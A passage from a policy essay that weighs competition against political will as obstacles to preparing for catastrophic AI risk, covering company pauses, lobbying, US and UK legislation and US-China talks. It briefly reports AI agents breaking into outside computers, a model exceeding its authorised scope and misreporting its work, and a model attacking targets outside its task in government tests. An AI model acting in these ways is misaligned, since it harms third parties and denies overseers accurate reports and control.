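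They accused Anthropic of weakening its safety commitments, lobbying for rules that suit it, and racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. The company did not immediately respond to The National, but it had already answered parts of the criticism. In an interview with *Time*, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, denied that the new policy was a U-turn, according to Exame (2026).

The first charge is correct about the pledge to pause, although the new policy also requires regular risk reports and, in some cases, outside review of them. The prospectus supports the third charge, describing a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. Mowshowitz infers that recursive self-improvement is the company's core business plan and that it won't slow down on its own. The February policy fits the claim that it won't slow down on its own, but Anthropic's decision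 on 30 November to postpone the main training of its next model counts somewhat against it.

Amodei had already given another critic, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, a list of decisions that he said had cost the company something. They included delaying its Mythos model, refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies, and a dispute with the Defense Department over how it could use Anthropic's models. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz accepts that these were expensive, but thinks circumstances forced several of them.

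The statement does not compare Anthropic with other developers. "Not a safe AI company" may be true of all of them, since Anthropic's D was the best grade in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 review of plans for extreme risks. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, thought the wording was too strong. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, replied to doubts about the statement's support by claiming that some organisations agreed privately but feared losing relationships or funding if they signed.

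### Lobbying and election money

If companies neglected safety only because they feared falling behind, they should welcome rules that bind their rivals too. California's SB 1047 tested this. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, undergo audits and be able to shut their models down, and made it easier for the state to sue them over catastrophic harm. The bill would have applied to every large developer doing business in California, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it in 2024. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules and that the bill might drive companies out of the state.

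Elon Musk supported the bill, although it would have applied to his own AI company. Anthropic proposed changes. After legislators made some of them, it wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not formally endorse it. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. Lobbying may have influenced him, but he gave other reasons and signed a weaker law a year later, so it is unclear from the veto alone how much the companies' opposition mattered.

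Their opposition suggests that rivalry is only part of the problem. A rule that binds everyone removes the disadvantage of being careful alone, but it still costs companies money and exposes them to lawsuits. Companies also compete with developers abroad, whom a state law may not cover.

Anthropic publicly supported SB 53 in 2025. The Center for AI Safety argues that the company backs rules it can already meet and resists those that would limit its plans. The draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 partly fits that account, because it would have overridden some state laws. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, replied that Congress should override state law only narrowly and in return for a strong national standard, and he promised to revise the text. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*,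 objects that the draft fell well short of such a standard. But the draft would also have let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous model, which would be an odd proposal from a company that only wanted to avoid constraints.

By September, both Amodei and Altman wanted governments to regulate the most powerful models and have them independently tested before release, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026). Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told the AP that the largest laboratories could use their reputation for safety to shut out smaller competitors. He may be right, but the rules may still be worth having. The treaty on CFCs worked even though DuPont stood to gain from it.

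The industry has also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a group of political committees whose donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025. It opposes separate AI laws in each state, and its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Industry money therefore went to both sides, though the early sum raised by Leading the Future was about six times Anthropic's donation.

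The number of winning candidates is a poor measure of what this money bought, because committees often support people who would have won anyway. The threat of an expensive campaign may also deter a legislator from proposing a bill, and that effect would not appear in election results.

### What the pauses of 2026 cost

The best evidence against the race argument is that companies slowed down on their own in 2026, after their agents broke into other organisations' computers.

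| Date | What the company stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks for the first; the large run resumed on 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity tests and its riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | No end date announced |
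| OpenAI, September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| Anthropic, November | The main training of its next model | At least six weeks |

The August pauses were short, and both companies still released a new model in September. The pauses show that a developer will stop to fix a fault that is public and embarrassing. A company trying to keep its lead could have done the same.

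Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was a bigger sacrifice, because OpenAI gave up a product it had nearly finished. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users accurately what it had done. Few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so the decision does not prove that OpenAI put safety ahead of profit. Altman also postponed OpenAI's own share sale, citing safety, though markets were unsettled at the time.

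Anthropic's six-week delay might cost it roughly $4 billion in revenue. Its revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, and would reach $24.4 billion in the next quarter if it grew as fast again. If all that growth came six weeks late, revenue would be about $20.5 billion. This estimate of the loss is probably too high, because Anthropic can keep selling the models it already has. Even so, the estimated loss is only about 3% of the cash and investments the company held in June.

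Losing customers to a rival could be more expensive. Kapoor and Narayanan think that competitors can match the best models within months, so a six-week delay might use up much of a developer's lead. Mowshowitz judges that Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI and others in the quarter of the August pause, so there is little sign that the pause hurt OpenAI. By October, when Anthropic published its prospectus, he considered its Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 before the public learned that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, so the decision to shelve Astra did not cause OpenAI to lose first place, but it may have helped Anthropic stay there.

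Anthropic kept releasing models when OpenAI paused in September, bringing out Sonnet 5.5 a few days later. OpenAI representatives told reporters that they had discussed a pause with Anthropic and Google, but no joint pause followed. Developers were thus willing to stop for weeks at their own expense, but none has yet stopped long enough for a rival to pull clearly ahead.

### Which precautions competition blocks

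Companies have mostly behaved as they would if commercial incentives were the main obstacle to preparedness. They readily published frameworks and promised to admit evaluators, which requires little sacrifice. Anthropic withdrew the one promise that might have forced it to stop while other companies continued, before that promise had been tested. Competition is probably the main obstacle to slowing down or giving safety a much larger share of computing power.

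Marks also wrote that many employees "desperately want to slow down". If he is right, an agreement binding every leading developer could change their behaviour quickly, even without new evidence about the danger. The companies could not easily make such an agreement themselves, because competition law restricts deals between rivals to limit what they produce.

Competition explains much less of the inaction on measures that only governments can take. An official emergency plan would cost developers almost nothing, and a federal requirement to report serious incidents would apply to their rivals too. Anthropic's own draft bill included common federal standards for incident reports. Congress could have adopted such a requirement without facing the kind of opposition that SB 1047 met, but it had not done so by early December 2026.

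## Whether political will is what holds preparedness back

Companies can pause a training run, but only governments can require audits or negotiate with other states. Politicians are more likely to do these things if voters give them credit. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) tested whether American voters reward spending that prevents disasters.

### Relief wins votes

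Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra studied nearly all of the 3,141 US counties over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county's vote for the president's party with federal spending there over the previous three years. They counted relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, separately from preparedness, such as flood defences. They also adjusted for each county's usual party loyalties and for national swings.

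When relief spending rose from $1 to $10 a head, the vote share of the president's party rose by about 0.77 percentage points. Preparedness spending brought the party no detectable gain. Yet a dollar of preparedness prevented an estimated $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle, and about $15 in the long run. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion on relief, almost 16 times as much.

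Spending over three years had much the same effect as spending in the last year, so short memories do not seem to be the reason. Voters rewarded relief only when it came as payments to individuals. Money for clearing a town's debris won no votes, and almost all preparedness spending also benefits a whole area rather than individuals. Voters also cannot see the flood that a levee prevented, though the study did not test that explanation directly.

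The $15 is an average. Governments probably fund the most useful projects first, so an extra dollar would buy less. Healy and Malhotra's main results concern presidential elections. Their preliminary analysis of Senate races was too imprecise for firm conclusions, and county totals cannot show why individuals voted as they did. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes later research that attributes opposition to a lack of information about the benefits. 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* draws on a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, and says that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness, which, if true, would partly explain why politicians neglect prevention.

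One programme suggests that visible preparedness can win votes. In the late 1990s Project Impact gave selected communities $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters together with local businesses. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democratic vote share there rose by 1.9 points relative to elsewhere, though Healy and Malhotra warn that other differences between the counties could explain this.

### Dangers nobody has experienced

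People can learn from floods and hurricanes because they recur. In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2016) argues that the inability to learn from experience justifies precautions against rare catastrophes better than uncertainty does. His title plays on the "tragedy of the commons", in which people overuse a shared resource, such as a fishery. CSER's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a summary of a lecture he gave at Cambridge, explains that societies can overcome such tragedies by learning from experience to act together. They cannot learn this way from a catastrophe that has never happened.

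Jonathan Wiener gives several reasons why people neglect catastrophic risks. People judge a danger by the examples that come to mind, and for these risks there are none. Their concern does not grow in proportion to the number of possible victims. Legal penalties also deter poorly when the damage would exceed what the culprit could pay. Wiener expects experts to worry more than the public about such risks, which reverses the usual pattern. He adds that precautions need careful analysis, because a badly chosen one could create another catastrophic risk.

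A disaster can change priorities even among people who did not suffer in it, as Hurricane Katrina did in California. Experts had warned about the state's weak levees before the storm struck New Orleans in 2005, but the state took large-scale action only afterwards. In 2006 Californians approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control with 64% of the vote. Support was 67% in Los Angeles County, although most of the money would protect other places.

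The effect may fade quickly. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and pumps as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. The questions differed, which accounts for some of the fall, but if a government waits two years after a warning shot to act, voters may no longer see the danger as a priority.

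### From Biden's order to Trump's accord

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to require companies to tell the government when they trained very large models and to share their safety test results. Donald Trump rescinded the order soon after returning to office in January 2025, so the United States had a binding federal duty on frontier developers for less than 15 months.

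An executive order is easier to undo than a statute because a later president can cancel it without Congress. Biden's administration had asked Congress to develop policies. A bipartisan Senate working group responded in 2024 by recommending at least $32 billion over three years to develop AI and put safeguards around it, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. Republican leaders then focused on innovation. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, acknowledged in November 2026 that "there's a perception that we haven't done anything."

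Trump's stated worry is losing to China, not extinction. In early summer 2026 he signed an order that lets companies submit new models for a voluntary 30-day safety review. The review excludes open-weight models, including those from Chinese companies. Former officials told Sanger and Volz that some officials wanted to do more but did not want to cross the president. Michael Garcia, who left the federal cybersecurity agency in June, said that technology executives had called Trump to complain about possible policies, which officials then changed or dropped.

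That is one former official's account. If it is accurate, commercial incentives and political will are hard to separate, because the companies' objections worked by changing what the president wanted. The account does not explain why Trump resisted regulation in September, when Altman and Amodei were asking for it.

That month was the best opportunity so far for a federal law. The agent attacks had made the danger vivid, Jacob Coxon had just resigned, and members of both parties had bills ready. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on a programme to test advanced AI at the Energy Department. Crises sometimes produce bipartisan laws, and Solender cites the large infrastructure, semiconductor and gun-safety laws that Congress passed after the pandemic and the January 2021 attack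 on the Capitol.

Congress passed none of the AI bills before the election. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said that AI companies could "self-police" and that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on 15 September. The House was about to begin a six-week recess that would last until after the election.

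Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, wanted to require a kill switch that companies, not the government, would control. Even this modest proposal looked unlikely to pass, and he told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms. In Kingdon's terms, people recognised the problem and had solutions to propose, but the politics were unfavourable.

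Congress has a partial defence, because a few weeks is very little time to settle a complicated law and neither party had agreed on a plan. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, was still working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Trump's position is harder to defend as a judgement about trade-offs, because calling the danger a hoax denies that there is a trade-off.

On 29 September Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. According to NDTV Profit, Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. A few days later he chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported.

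The accord is a promise, the third step of response. Six of the most important companies had accepted outside auditors in principle, and the president had endorsed them, so neither industry opposition nor doubt about the usefulness of audits fully explains why audits remain voluntary and no federal law requires them. But the companies may have signed because the accord had no penalties, and they might still fight a law that included them.

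Meanwhile, staffing and budget cuts have weakened the federal cybersecurity agency's ability to detect and respond to threats, according to *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale. The firm expects Congress to raise similar concerns about the former AI Safety Institute, which the administration has renamed twice and whose name now includes "Super Intelligence".

### What voters meant by "AI and data centers"

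Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them at least 259 seats to the Republicans' 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. An NBC exit poll found that 56% of voters considered AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. This does not by itself show that most Americans voted for protection against catastrophic AI risk.

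The question cannot support that conclusion, because it combines two subjects, AI and data centers. A voter might have been thinking of an electricity bill, a lost job, a noisy data center nearby or human extinction. News reports also describe the question differently. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* says it covered AI and data centers, while Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, mention only data centers. They report that 23% of voters chose "crucial" and 33% "major", and that 76% would oppose a new data center in their community.

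Voters in ten states backed nearly all of the 41 local measures to restrict data centers. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centers represent people's fears of losing their jobs to AI and of rising energy prices. His group campaigns on AI safety, so he had every reason to mention catastrophe if he thought it had moved many votes. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* calls data centers a "convenient proxy" for larger debates about the future.

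Los Angeles Times' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies, poll shows* (2026) describes another survey, of about 100,000 voters, that asked about AI separately from data centers. About a quarter called AI a crucial factor in their vote, while about nine in ten called the cost of living a crucial or major factor. About six in ten thought AI would do more to hurt society than to help it. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that people who expect AI to do more harm than good mostly oppose a data center nearby. Neither poll shows which harm people had in mind.

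Jonathan Wiener's prediction that experts worry more than the public is hard to test with these figures. The public is worried about AI, perhaps more than many experts, but its worries seem to be mostly about visible harms. Healy and Malhotra noted a similar contrast between airport security, on which governments spent heavily after the attacks of 2001, and most flood defences. They suggest that one difference is that voters can see airport security. A data center is also easy for voters to see and oppose, but they see nothing when an incident report prevents a disaster in a laboratory.

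Politicians may respond first to the more visible effects of AI. Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect households from the electricity costs of data centers. That vote is weak evidence of support for safety rules. Still, some of the election's winners had campaigned on catastrophic risk or worked on it before, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law on frontier models and now enters the House.

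### Three bills for the new Congress

The FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act differ in how far they would intervene. The table relies on *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a summary of the bills by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

| Bill | What it would require of developers | What the government could stop |
|---|---|---|
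| FRONTIER Act | Safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits | Development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A technical means of shutting their systems down | Systems that cause certain catastrophic incidents |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No release of superintelligence, and a pause in advanced development | All advanced development, until a federal safety agency exists |

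The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary act before harm occurred. It would also cover models that a company uses only internally, which European law may not cover. The emergency power depends on somebody warning the secretary in time, so the reports and audits matter as much as the emergency order.

The AI Kill Switch Act would give a similar power to the secretary of homeland security, but only after a system has caused one of the kinds of incident listed in the act. A switch is an inexpensive safeguard against a system that people know is out of control. It would have helped little at the start of the attack on Hugging Face, because the people running the test had not noticed the attack, and it cannot shut down open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Kennedy's version avoids giving officials a power they could abuse, but relies on the company to notice the danger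 and act against its own product.

The third bill's definition of superintelligence is a problem. It lists several abilities, including speeding up AI research, entering secured systems without permission and continuing to run when a human tries to stop it. Existing models already speed up research, and some have broken into secured systems. The ban could cover models already on sale if one ability were enough, but if all were required, a developer might avoid it by disputing whether its model had one of them. The pause would also end when the agency was set up, even if no one had yet learned to control such a system.

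Reports, audits and a kill switch are worth having even if catastrophe is unlikely. So lack of political will explains the failure to pass the first two bills better than it explains resistance to the third.

### The veto, the committees and the states

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats will have to win over at least four Republicans. Trump can then veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Even if no Democrat defected, the party would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

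The first target looks attainable. Hawley and Kennedy have sponsored their own bills, and Ted Cruz, the outgoing chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, told the Associated Press that he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk. The second target is much harder to reach while Trump calls the danger a hoax. He might sign a law that made his own accord binding, but he has repeatedly said that AI needs little regulation.

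Democrats also disagree about who should write the law. AI affects defence, employment and energy, so several committees can claim it. Hickenlooper wants a single select committee, and Senator Chris Van Hollen favoured a joint one with the House. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a select panel to keep their jurisdictions. On 1 December Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Van Hollen, and Lau and colleagues write that Schumer has not given his view. This dispute does not stem from evidence or industry pressure, and a party that considered the matter urgent could settle it quickly.

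Pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, is more difficult. The version of the FRONTIER Act before Congress in September would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, which put off some safety advocates and Democrats. Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has opposed a broad override, and 26 state attorneys general asked Congress to prohibit pre-emption. Lori Trahan, who wrote the bill with Republican Jay Obernolte, is now revising it so that it would not override stricter state laws. The new version would also require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes.

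Each side has a reason to hold out. For companies and many Republicans, the main attraction of a federal bill is probably that it would replace several state laws with one national rule, while Democrats do not want to give up California's law for a weaker one. A compromise might pre-empt state rules only on subjects where the federal law is at least as strict. Without such a compromise, both parties could want a law and still fail to pass one.

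Congress acts more quickly when AI policy concerns China. Lau and colleagues report that in November Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. The scandal strengthened a bipartisan push for tighter limits on chip exports. Speaker Johnson, who would let AI companies police themselves, joined the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, in supporting binding restrictions on chips in the annual defence bill. The timing depended on a scandal, which is what we would expect if political will were the main obstacle.

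In November, House members from both parties took a smaller step that did not need the president's signature by forming an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which already has more than two dozen members. It plans to use its contacts in industry and the intelligence services to find out what went wrong after an incident and to advise Congress. As a caucus it cannot demand documents, but it might reduce the weeks legislators otherwise spend working out what happened.

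### Britain's missing bill

Britain is a useful comparison because its government has far more evidence about frontier models than most and does not face a hostile legislature. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and the party won a large majority. The government's *Artificial intelligence update*, published on 7 September 2026, listed no frontier AI bill.

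A week after the update, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Its concern was human rights, which cover much more than catastrophe, so even a government that followed its advice might put off regulating frontier models.

Uncertainty is a poor explanation for the delay, because the EU passed binding rules with less evidence than one British government test provides. The AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release with the company's cybersecurity safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its task without being asked to, The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

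Britain may have a diplomatic reason to wait. The *Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration. The government also wants American companies to invest in Britain. Because Britain is a much smaller market than the EU, powerful foreign companies might respond to a British law by releasing their models there late or not at all. But a requirement to report incidents is unlikely to drive them away. A government with a large majority that has not kept its promise most plausibly lacks the will to pass such an undemanding measure.

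### Fear of a rival state

The American argument for moving fast rests on China, and it can be read in two ways. Trump may think that both countries would be safer if both slowed down, but that neither can trust the other to do so. That is a coordination problem, like the one between the two companies in the previous section, and it would remain however much he cared about the danger. Or he may want to race even if China agreed to stop, because he thinks the danger is small and the potential gain is large. In that case political will is the obstacle, and he would keep racing even if the US could verify perfectly that China had stopped.

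The United States and China have at least begun to talk. After Xi Jinping, China's leader, visited Washington in September, the United States announced a channel for the two governments to report AI incidents to each other and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). China calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. Neither the channel nor the dialogue limits what companies in either country may build.

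The channel resembles the convention on early notification that followed Chernobyl, with the advantage that the two sides set it up before a disaster. To be useful, it needs an agreed definition of an incident and officials who will answer at once. It could also build some of the trust needed for a harder agreement, though it would not solve how to verify a limit on AI research.

Trump's own words suggest that coordination is only part of the problem. If mistrust of China were all that held him back, he would be keen to find a way to check its compliance with an agreement. When a reporter asked him in September about extinction, he mentioned Xi's coming visit, but talked about the state dinner instead of a possible agreement on AI. By May 2026, his administration had also approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers, although none had been shipped. A government that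 treated every month of its lead as vital would probably not have approved these sales, though their defenders argue that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology.

Many precautions would shorten that lead only slightly. Suppose American developers are six months ahead, and each new model has to wait 30 days for a safety review. If they keep developing the next model during each review, the delays do not add up, and the lead shrinks once, to about five months. Trump has said that the United States leads China "by a pretty good period", and a longer lead makes such a delay easier to accept. An emergency plan or a duty to report incidents would slow developers even less. The EU has required incident reports despite having the same rivals.

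To slow the whole field, however, a president would need an agreement with China that both countries could check, and reaching it might take years even if both leaders wanted it.
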